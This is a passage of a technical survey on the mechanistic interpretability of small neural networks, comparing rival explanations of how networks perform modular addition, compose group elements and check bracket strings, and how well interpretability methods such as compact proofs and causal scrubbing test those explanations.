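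The account does very well by the standard of decoding or fit, at least for the main network. It also passes the interventions described above, several of which improved performance. But the evidence is weaker for the MLP layer than for the embedding and the output. The waves in the embedding and the rank-10 output matrix come straight from the weights, and trigonometry guarantees the rest of the final step. For the MLP layer, the researchers established which waves go in and which come out, and fitted curves to the neurons in between, but they did not derive from the weights why 512 ReLU neurons should turn the input waves into the output waves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the layer was still being treated as a black box, and that describing it by its output on every input gives no understanding of how it works inside.

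The account therefore does not prove a bound. One obstacle to a proof is the path that bypasses the MLP layer. Removing it leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the loss almost fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. It is reasonable to ignore this path when looking for the algorithm, but a proof would have to include it, along with the 79 neurons and the unexplained part of all the other neurons.

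The account is also not a mechanistic estimate. The formula correctly predicts perfect accuracy, but its five coefficients come from a fit to the logits on every pair of inputs. Someone with only the weights could not use the formula to calculate the network's accuracy without first working out what the MLP layer does with the waves it receives.

In a later review posted under his article with Lieberum, Nanda wrote that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". He considered the work a rigorous and successful case of reverse engineering, but said that people overrate it, that its techniques are very specific to modular addition, and that even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret.

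*The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, still credits the 2023 study with having "fully reverse-engineered" the algorithm. Four months earlier, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had written in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that prior work did not fully explain how neurons tuned to single frequencies combine into a solution. They offer their own "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler network with no attention heads.

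## The layer that the first account of modular addition left closed

Yip and colleagues wanted to derive the MLP layer's outputs from its weights, the step that Nanda and colleagues had left out. Their test, taken from work on compact proofs, was whether an explanation of the layer would let a program bound the layer's behaviour on all inputs without running it on every one.

They didn't attempt this on the original network. They chose a variant with fixed attention, which adds in a different way.

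### Averaging two points on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had ordinary learned attention. In others, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads always treated a and b equally. Such a head can only average a term that depends on a with a term that depends on b, whereas the clock algorithm requires multiplying them.

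Suppose the embedding places the numbers on a circle with frequency k, and write w for 2πk/p as before. The average of the points for a and b is then

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket gives a direction that depends only on the sum, and the factor in front gives a length that depends only on the difference. On a 12-hour clock, with 30° per hour, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies at 60°, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies directly opposite, at 240°. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the method the "pizza" algorithm.

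To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 60° is 120°, the position of 4, and twice 240° is 480°, which is the same position. Zhong and colleagues showed how ReLU neurons could do this approximately. The quantity |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t, and two neurons can produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They saw similar but more complicated combinations in trained networks. At each frequency, the logit for a candidate c is then roughly

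|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock formula, but the first is new and makes the method fail on some inputs. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle. The correct sums are 8 and 10, but later layers receive the same point, (0, 0), in both cases and can't produce different answers. In the formula, w(a−b) is half a turn for both pairs, so the first factor is cos 90° = 0 and every logit is zero.

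With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close enough for small errors elsewhere to decide the answer. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% when they also kept three fainter circles at twice the frequency, on which numbers nearly opposite on the original circles are neighbours.

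Two measurements support the claim that this network averages the two embeddings. If only the average matters, a small change to either embedding should have the same effect on the logits. The similarity between these effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in one with learned attention. The researchers also compared both formulas with the logits of the fixed-attention network after isolating one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%.

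They then blended fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched later. But this classification covers only networks that put the numbers on circles, which were 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or curves in three dimensions, and the paper does not settle how these networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the attention and the width. Still, an explanation of the circular networks does not cover the others, even those with perfect accuracy.

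### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues took networks with fixed attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 59, and studied one in detail. Its four key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. The researchers noticed two regularities in its weights.

Nearly every neuron works at a single frequency. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input and one accounts for more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. These two frequencies are almost always the same. The phases, or how far each wave is shifted along its axis, are also related. If the wave entering a neuron has phase φ, the wave in its output weights has phase 2φ, with an R-squared above 0.99.

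Leaving aside the length factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| and a weight for each neuron, a neuron with phase φ therefore contributes

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. The neuron is most active when w(a+b)/2 equals −φ. Its output weights favour the candidate for which wc equals −2φ, and in that case this is the right answer. For other sums that activate it, its preference is somewhat off. These errors cancel if there is a neuron for every possible phase, because

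∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

when φ runs over the full circle from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that the logits need.

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. At frequency 12, the average gap of 0.054 radians between phases implies about 116 neurons. Yip and colleagues sorted them by phase and drew each one as a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase and whose width comes from the neuron's weight. The total area of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, as in numerical integration. This explains how many neurons with staggered phases can together double an angle, even though the layer can't multiply and no neuron can double the angle alone.

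### A bound without running the inputs

The rectangle picture also gives a bound on the error. Yip and colleagues first split off a part of the ReLU that contributes nothing to the integral. The slope of the remaining curve is at most 2 for all a, b and c, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of its rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons, regardless of the number of input pairs. Another term accounts for phases that are not exactly doubled.

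The table gives the error relative to the average size of the integral. A bound of 1 or more would be useless, because an estimate of zero would do as well.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bound, from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so the explanation passes the test, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. The gaps between phases at frequency 12 have a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as their average, which is about what random scattering would produce. Crowded and sparse stretches partly compensate for each other, and Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to compute this effect efficiently.

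The bound also covers only part of the layer. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the figures above concern only the second part. The first part integrates to zero, but it does affect the logits. An appendix applies the method to the complete ReLU. At frequency 12, the best bound is 0.55, while the integral averages 0.42, so the bound is uninformative. At the other frequencies, the bound falls between 0.34 and 0.40, just below that average. None of these bounds includes the neurons' constant terms or the path around the layer. The result certifies that one step of the explanation is roughly right but, unlike the proofs for the networks that find the largest number, it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

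To see whether the account holds more widely, the researchers trained 150 more networks from different random starts. Of the 151, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron they considered, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The researchers calculated errors only for those 100, which had 358 key frequencies in total. The measured errors were all below 0.1 at 295 of these frequencies, where the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for estimating zero. The account therefore describes most of the networks well. However, the phases were evenly spaced in only 54 of the 100, by a fairly loose criterion.

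### The wrong formula fits better

Yip and colleagues compared both formulas with the complete logits of their main network. The clock formula fit better, with an R-squared of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. This was puzzling at first because the network had fixed attention, so its heads could not carry out the multiplication in the clock algorithm.

A second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, explains this. Its phase is about twice the neuron's main phase plus half a turn. By the same kind of integral, this wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. That term is positive for the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm is weak.

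The table shows what each wave in this network contributes to the right answer for 30 + 3 = 33, leaving out the constants that set the waves' relative strength.

| Frequency | Angle between 30 and 3 | Main wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 177° | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 85° | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| 21 | 140° | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 22 | 24° | 0.98 | −0.91 |

At frequency 12, the two numbers are almost opposite and the main wave contributes almost nothing. The second wave compensates for this, and it reduces the output at frequency 22, where the main wave is strong. The logits then depend less on the difference between a and b, so they look more like clock logits. For the contribution of the |x|/2 part alone, the pizza formula had an R-squared of 0.99. In the other networks, about 84% of neurons also had their second-strongest wave at twice the main frequency.

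This weakens one piece of evidence for the original account, the close fit of the clock formula to the logits. A network can produce such logits without the clock algorithm, so measurements inside the network are needed to determine which algorithm it uses. The integral account also does not necessarily apply to the original network, because that network had learned attention and its MLP layer did not receive a plain average of the two numbers.

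### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really different. Their 2025 paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the exact theorem, for example, a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, and only one number belongs to both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but waves can narrow the candidates more loosely. On a wave of frequency 12, numbers five apart are neighbours, because 5 × 12 is 60, one more than 59. If the wave peaks at 0, it is positive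 there and up to 14 steps of five away in either direction, which covers 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Combining several frequencies gives the right answer the highest score.

They also derived how many frequencies this takes. If a network adds up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies and equal weights, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

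m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.3. Four frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4, on a scale where the right answer scores 4. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with many different moduli. This helps explain why trained transformers settle on a handful of frequencies.

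The paper corrects the impression that the two algorithms have nothing in common, but its description is too general to explain how a particular layer does the narrowing. It also relies on a "simple neuron model", in which the input to a neuron is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons with polynomials that include products of the two waves. Part of the difference may arise because those polynomials describe activations after the ReLU, while the simple neuron model describes the input to it.

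*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that all 59² inputs form in each group's activations before the ReLU. Averaging two points on a circle should give a filled disc, while the clock algorithm should give a bare circle. They found discs in networks with both fixed and learned attention, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In that network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. The paper concludes that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

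That conclusion is probably too strong. The theorem behind it rules out the clock by assuming simple neurons, whose inputs contain no products. The rest of the case depends on measurements, which are mixed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the two kinds of network with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. The statistic was about 0.02 to 0.03 for the inputs at which neurons are most active, but about 0.77 for the symmetry measure from *The Clock and the Pizza*, which they label a very strong difference. They also report in an appendix that some neurons in networks with learned attention do receive products, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinear layer.

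Networks with learned attention seem to do mostly averaging and a little multiplication. That would be compatible with the original network, in which only two of the four heads multiplied. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come closer to the original design than Yip and colleagues, but they compare shapes and give no bound on the layer's error. It still seems to be an open question whether the integral account holds for the network with modulus 113, and how tightly.

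### Where the phases come from

Neither the rectangles nor the discs explain why training produces doubled phases. He and colleagues address this in networks without attention, using 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Their networks also show one frequency per neuron and doubled phases. Within each frequency, the phases are spread so evenly around the circle that unwanted terms cancel, and the researchers compare this to a majority vote.

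They explain each neuron's single frequency by a "lottery ticket" mechanism. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases closest to the doubled relation, grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

Most of the theory replaces the ReLU with squaring, which makes the sums easy to work out. If the phases are perfectly even and all frequencies are present, the logits have a peak at x + y and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 8, the correct peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 6 and 16. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but the false peaks are why He and colleagues describe a "flawed" indicator of the correct sum. They also offer an explanation of how the mechanism arises, which the earlier accounts lacked.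 But unlike the original network, the networks they interpret use all 11 possible frequencies and, in the main experiments, train on every input pair.

The shape of the waves is also unsettled. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks without attention on addition modulo 97, with 256 neurons and separate weights for a and b. The input weights came out close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, rather than smooth cosines. The output phase was the sum of the two input phases, which reduces to the doubled phase when both inputs share the same weights. Square waves may suit the ReLU slightly better, since they gave 98.5% accuracy in networks of this size that Swaroop built by hand, compared with 97.9% for cosines. Networks with other activation functions did not produce square waves.

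Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong, and they were right on only 0.40% of unseen pairs. He read off each neuron's frequency and phases, replaced the weights with ideal waves, and set all strengths to 1 and all constant terms to 0. The rebuilt networks were right on 95.8%. The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, so the information must have been in the trained weights. Cosines did nearly as well as square waves, at 94.3%, so this experiment gives little evidence about the shape of the waves.

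Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The evidence comes from one task and one architecture, and the paper hardly analyses the output weights beyond their frequency and phase. An auditor who examined only the frequencies and phases of these networks could find a nearly correct method for addition in a network that gets almost every new sum wrong.

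## Networks that compose symmetries, and two rival explanations

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) set out to explain the small networks that learn any task in that family. Later that year, another team trained the same kind of network and reported a different algorithm.

The tasks all involve composing two members of a finite group. A group is a set of actions in which doing one action after another always has the same effect as a single action in the set. Doing nothing counts as an action, and every action can be undone by another in the set. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group. Suppose y swaps the first two objects in a row, and x moves every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Starting from A B C D E, y gives B A C D E, and x then gives E B A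 C D. The network receives x and y and must output the single reordering, written xy, that has the same effect as y followed by x. Applying x first gives A E B C D instead, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

The rotations of a regular polygon with 113 sides also form a group, and composing them is the same task as addition modulo 113.

For their main experiment, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with 128 ReLU neurons and no attention on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of reorderings. Nothing nonlinear happens between the inputs and the neurons, so each neuron comes down to three lists of 120 numbers, l, r and u. The neuron adds

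u(z) · ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

to the logit for candidate z. The dispute is about what these lists contain and how the neurons work together.

### Matrices that multiply like symmetries

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three reflections and three rotations, including the rotation that does nothing. Each symmetry acts on the plane as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the composed symmetry. Such an assignment of matrices is called a representation, usually written ρ. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations.

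A matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the symmetry that does nothing, 0 for each reflection and −1 for each of the other two rotations. The trace can therefore be used to recognize the right answer. If z equals xy, combining xy with the inverse of z gives the symmetry that does nothing, so the trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹ is 2. For any other z, the trace is 0 or −1.

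According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network stores ρ(x) and ρ(y) in its input lists, multiplies them in the neurons, and uses its output lists to compute the trace. For the rotations of a polygon, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this method.

Their main network used two irreducible representations. The sign representation assigns +1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they accounted for almost all the variation in the input lists, and their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activations that corresponds to the standard representation of xy, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from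 guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm doesn't use had no effect on the loss.

This evidence meets the standards of decoding and intervention, but it says little about how the neurons multiply matrices. For the sign representation, the researchers could read the method from the weights. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

They expected something similar for the standard representation, which 119 of the 128 neurons served, but did not work it out. Only 11% of the variance in those neurons corresponded to the product, and 77% to x or y alone.

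Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on six other groups, and transformers on all seven, and found the same general pattern. However, in four networks like the main one, trained on the five-object task from different random starts, the traces explained between 39% and 85% of the variance in the logits. The researchers said this was because ReLU neurons can multiply only approximately, and maintained that they understood the important algorithms completely.

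### Sorting symmetries into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six. When they plotted one neuron's input values for all the reorderings, they saw only a few distinct values. The reorderings that shared a value formed a coset.

For example, two of the triangle's six symmetries leave corner 1 in place, the one that does nothing and one reflection. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the group. Carrying out a given symmetry after either of them sends corner 1 to the same place, so the six symmetries fall into three cosets of two, according to where corner 1 goes. Sorting them by which corner ends up in the place of corner 1 gives a second set of cosets.

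With five objects, one neuron might help determine whether xy moves the object in place 1 to place 4. Its value for y depends only on where y sends place 1, and its value for x depends only on which place x sends to place 4. These two places are the same exactly when xy moves 1 to 4. Suppose places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts the value for y from the value for x. In the example above, y sends place 1 to place 2, so its value is 2, and x sends place 3 to place 4, so its value is 0. The difference is −2, which isn't zero, so xy does not move 1 to 4. ReLU turns −2 into 0, but a second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 2 and lowers the logits of all candidates that move 1 to 4.

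For places 1 and 3, the difference is 0, because y sends 1 to 2 and x sends 2 to 3. Neither neuron fires, so candidates that move 1 to 3 keep their scores. There are 25 such combinations of places, and together they rule out every wrong answer. Other subgroups allow similar schemes.

Stander and colleagues measured how closely each neuron fits this description by dividing its variance within cosets by its total variance. They tried all 156 subgroups of the five-object group and all 1,455 of the six-object group. For over 99.2% of neurons the lowest ratio was below 1, and for most of those it was below 10⁻⁶. They then removed every neuron whose lowest ratio was above 10⁻⁵ from the five-object networks. The median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, but at least three quarters of the networks kept perfect accuracy.

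They also intervened on the networks to test specific parts of the account. For example, reversing the sign of only one input's values should stop matching places from cancelling, and accuracy did fall to zero. They claim to "completely reverse engineer" the networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

### Why both explanations passed their tests

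The two accounts predict nearly the same measurements. For any candidate z, the trace in the standard representation is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. On the triangle, doing nothing leaves three corners in place, a reflection leaves one, and a rotation leaves none. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces listed earlier. A network that counts matching places will therefore produce logits that fit the trace formula, even if it never multiplies two matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that two reorderings share.

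The overlap extends to the neurons. If a list of values depends only on where a reordering sends one object, and the five possible values add up to zero, then the list is a weighted sum of matrix entries from the standard representation. A search for that representation will find such a list, and removing the representation will also remove the coset neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had seen the embeddings cluster by coset in one plot. They reported this in an appendix and said it was hard to tell whether it meant anything.

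The interventions by Stander and colleagues did not resolve this either. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated them on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so a network cannot sort the group's elements into useful cosets. The table shows mean accuracy.

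| Intervention | Five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues had taken the last result as evidence for the coset account, because the loss also fell, which the representation account does not predict. But the loss fell in the networks for addition too. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it only weakly.

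### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines the other two. Any symmetry of the triangle only rearranges the three arrows that run from its centre to its corners. The researchers use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation rearranges in this way. For the standard representation of the five-object group, the smallest ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

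Each neuron then has a pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set, and its three lists are, up to scaling,

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

where a is a fixed direction. The lists consist of weighted sums of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. The input lists are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because they depend only on where a symmetry (or its inverse) sends one vector. What neither team had noticed is how the neurons are related to one another. Every pair of vectors has a neuron, or several that add up to one, all pairs carry equal weight, and all the neurons in the set share the same direction a.

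On the triangle this takes nine neurons, one for each ordered pair of arrows. If the arrows measure 1, 0 and −1 along a, and the output values are −2/3 for candidates that send b′ to b and 1/3 for the rest, the nine neurons together give the right answer a logit of 4/3. Two wrong answers get 1/3 and three get −2/3. These numbers are the same for every x and y, because changing the inputs only changes which neuron makes which contribution to the logits.

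The account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation of the five-object group much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, although both are irreducible and use 4 × 4 matrices. The sign-multiplied representation needs at least 100 neurons because its smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, while the standard one needs only 25.

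### What the proofs could certify

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a compact proof. They trained 100 networks on the five-object task and labelled each neuron with its vectors. A program uses these labels to construct an ideal network that follows the formulas exactly. It runs the ideal network on one input pair to find the right answer's lead over the others, which is the same for every pair. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones, and certifies each input pair for which this difference is too small to overturn the lead. Wrong labels can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, excluding the time to find the labels, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input pair.

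For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The guaranteed accuracy was either nearly 100% or zero for most networks, and it averaged 50.4%. Running every input showed that the true accuracy averaged 100%.

A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two input values cancel, but not what they add up to otherwise, and it leaves the output values largely open. The program therefore has to assume the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues caution that a bound of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation, because they may have been too pessimistic in turning the explanation into a proof. They describe no separate program for the representation account, which left the ReLU step as a black box, but they say they could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

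They found that 55 of the 100 networks fitted the ρ-set account, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The two averages imply that the guarantees for the other 45 averaged close to zero. In some of those 45, the direction a differed between neurons. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked the neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum in the way that Yip and colleagues described for modular addition.

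All 100 networks had the single-representation neurons that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the cosets that Stander and colleagues reported. An auditor who checked only for these properties would have considered every network explained. The ρ-set account explained a smaller share of networks on other groups, failing for 48% of those trained on reorderings of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even reorderings of five objects.

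More recent work has not clearly settled how the remaining networks compute their answers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training produces the representations, but all three teams had found representations in the weights, so this does not decide between their accounts. According to an undated talk abstract from the Fields Institute, the seemingly conflicting descriptions all implement the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the procedure that McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition. Even if that is right, such a general description would still have to account for the missing neurons and the varying directions before it could be used to guarantee the accuracy of the 45 networks that the ρ-set proof could not cover.

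## Transformers that check brackets

The networks that compose symmetries always receive two inputs. Strings of brackets vary in length, and the brackets can be nested, so a network that checks them has to track which brackets are still open.

With one type of bracket, the textbook method is to keep a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. For `(())()`, the count runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the string is balanced. For `())(`, it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. This count also ends at zero, but the string is unbalanced because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

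Counting unclosed brackets isn't enough when there are several types of bracket. In the string ( [ ) ], the count goes 1, 2, 1, 0, just as it does in ( [ ] ), even though the brackets cross. Programmers instead use a list called a stack. They add each opening bracket to the end and remove the last one when its matching closing bracket arrives. After ( [ the last item is [, so the only closing bracket allowed is ]. The correctly nested strings form a Dyck language, which is called bounded if the nesting depth is limited.

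Researchers have trained transformers both to judge whether a finished string of brackets is balanced and to predict the next bracket in an unfinished one.

### Swapping activations between strings

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for testing explanations and applied it to the first version. The network had three layers with two attention heads each and was trained on 100,000 strings of up to 40 round brackets. Every position could attend to every other, and the network gave its answer at a start token in front of the string. On random strings, about 26% of which were balanced, it was right 99.99% of the time.

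In the researchers' explanation, the network does something close to a running count from right to left. At each position, a head in the first layer averages over the brackets from there to the end, which gives the share that are opening brackets. A balanced string must pass two tests. The share must be one half for the whole string, and it must never be more than one half from any later position. The string ) ( passes the first test but fails the second, because the share at its last position is 1. The MLP layers compute the results, two later heads copy the result of the first test to the start token, and a third head does the same for the second test.

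Causal scrubbing checks such an explanation by replacing a component's output with its output on a different string. The explanation determines which strings are allowed. If a head carries only the result of the first test, its output on any other string with the same result should work equally well. Components the explanation leaves out take their outputs from a random string. Each route through the network has its own replacements, so the scrubbed network never processes the original string. If it still gives the right answer for that string, the explanation has captured the information that matters.

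The first version of the explanation allowed the researchers to swap in outputs from the string `) (`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But the two heads for the first test also respond to a closing bracket at the start, so the swap introduced evidence of imbalance into balanced strings. Adding the check for a closing bracket at the start to the explanation improved its score.

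The score is the share of the loss recovered, where 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is the loss after shuffling the labels.

| Version of the explanation | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Two tests carried by three heads | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Also checks that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
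| Also says where the first test gets its input | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead splits the second test by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with corrected shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Details of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### What the percentages conceal

The most detailed explanation recovers 72% of the loss. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% on the same scale. One of the researchers later pointed out this comparison and said they should have included it. The network is very confident, so a swap that leads it to a wrong answer produces a large loss. The scrubbed network is still more accurate than always answering "unbalanced", which would be right 74% of the time. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would also bring its loss below that of the constant guess,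 but gave no result.

The scores also distinguish poorly between explanations. On the routes for the first test, the first-layer head is supposed to supply the share of opening brackets. Replacing its output there with its output on random strings still recovered 84%, compared with 88% when the replacements agreed on the test. The researchers reasonably took this gap as evidence that the head matters, but it is only four points.

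A more specific explanation can score higher for a bad reason. When the researchers split the input to the second-test head into several parts and drew each part from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that mixing the strings had obscured signals that contradicted the explanation, and they did not count the increase as support.

Some of the explanation's gaps are known. The last-layer head that carries the first test often also responds to strings that fail only the second. Some evidence suggests that this head receives information about those failures from another head that the explanation leaves out. The first-layer head also gives some attention to earlier brackets, which is why correcting the shares helped. The tests left out the deliberately difficult strings in the training data because the network struggled with them, although an auditor would particularly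 want to know about those strings.

### Many attention patterns for one task

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies the second version of the task, predicting the next bracket. "Myopic" here describes methods that examine one component at a time, such as a single head's attention pattern. Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported in 2020 that heads trained on this task attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, as expected if the network works like a stack. Wen and colleagues asked whether a network has to work that way.

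Their main theorem concerns transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes the second only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, the network adds up a vector from each earlier bracket, weighted by attention, then rescales the sum to a fixed length. Call the sum v, and suppose a matching pair of brackets contributes a vector p. Inserting n copies of the pair doesn't change which bracket may come next, but it changes the sum to v + n·p. If p isn't zero, the rescaled sum approaches the direction of p as n grows, and the information in v about the last unmatched bracket is gradually lost. A network that is right at every length must therefore have p = 0.

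The two brackets in a pair can cancel each other regardless of which closing bracket comes last only if the difference between their attention scores is the same for every such closing bracket. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also proved that, conversely, when the condition holds, a transformer with suitable value vectors and a large enough MLP layer can solve the task.

Even completely uniform attention meets the condition, since all the differences are zero. Take the string ( [ ] and let R₁ stand for an opening round bracket at depth 1, with R₂ and S₂ for round and square brackets at depth 2. If every closing bracket contributes the negative of its partner's vector, the sum is

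R₁ + S₂ − S₂ + R₂ − R₂ = R₁

Only the unmatched bracket is left, so the next closing bracket must be round. A plot of the attention would show equal weights everywhere and no sign of a stack. Trained networks still reached over 99% accuracy when the researchers forced them to use uniform attention.

The theorem shows only that such solutions exist, and training might still favour the stack. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types and a maximum depth of four. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The researchers also compared the second layer's attention across 40 random starts by summing the squared differences between pairs of attention tables. On a test string of 16 brackets, the average difference was 2.20 with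 position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated tables.

When the first layer supplied only type and depth, as the theorem assumes, the average difference fell to 0.24. The patterns still changed with the learning rate and the encoding of type and depth, but different random starts gave similar results. So the solutions varied most in networks that the theorem does not strictly cover. In another set of experiments, the first layers were also similar, and most of the variation was in later layers.

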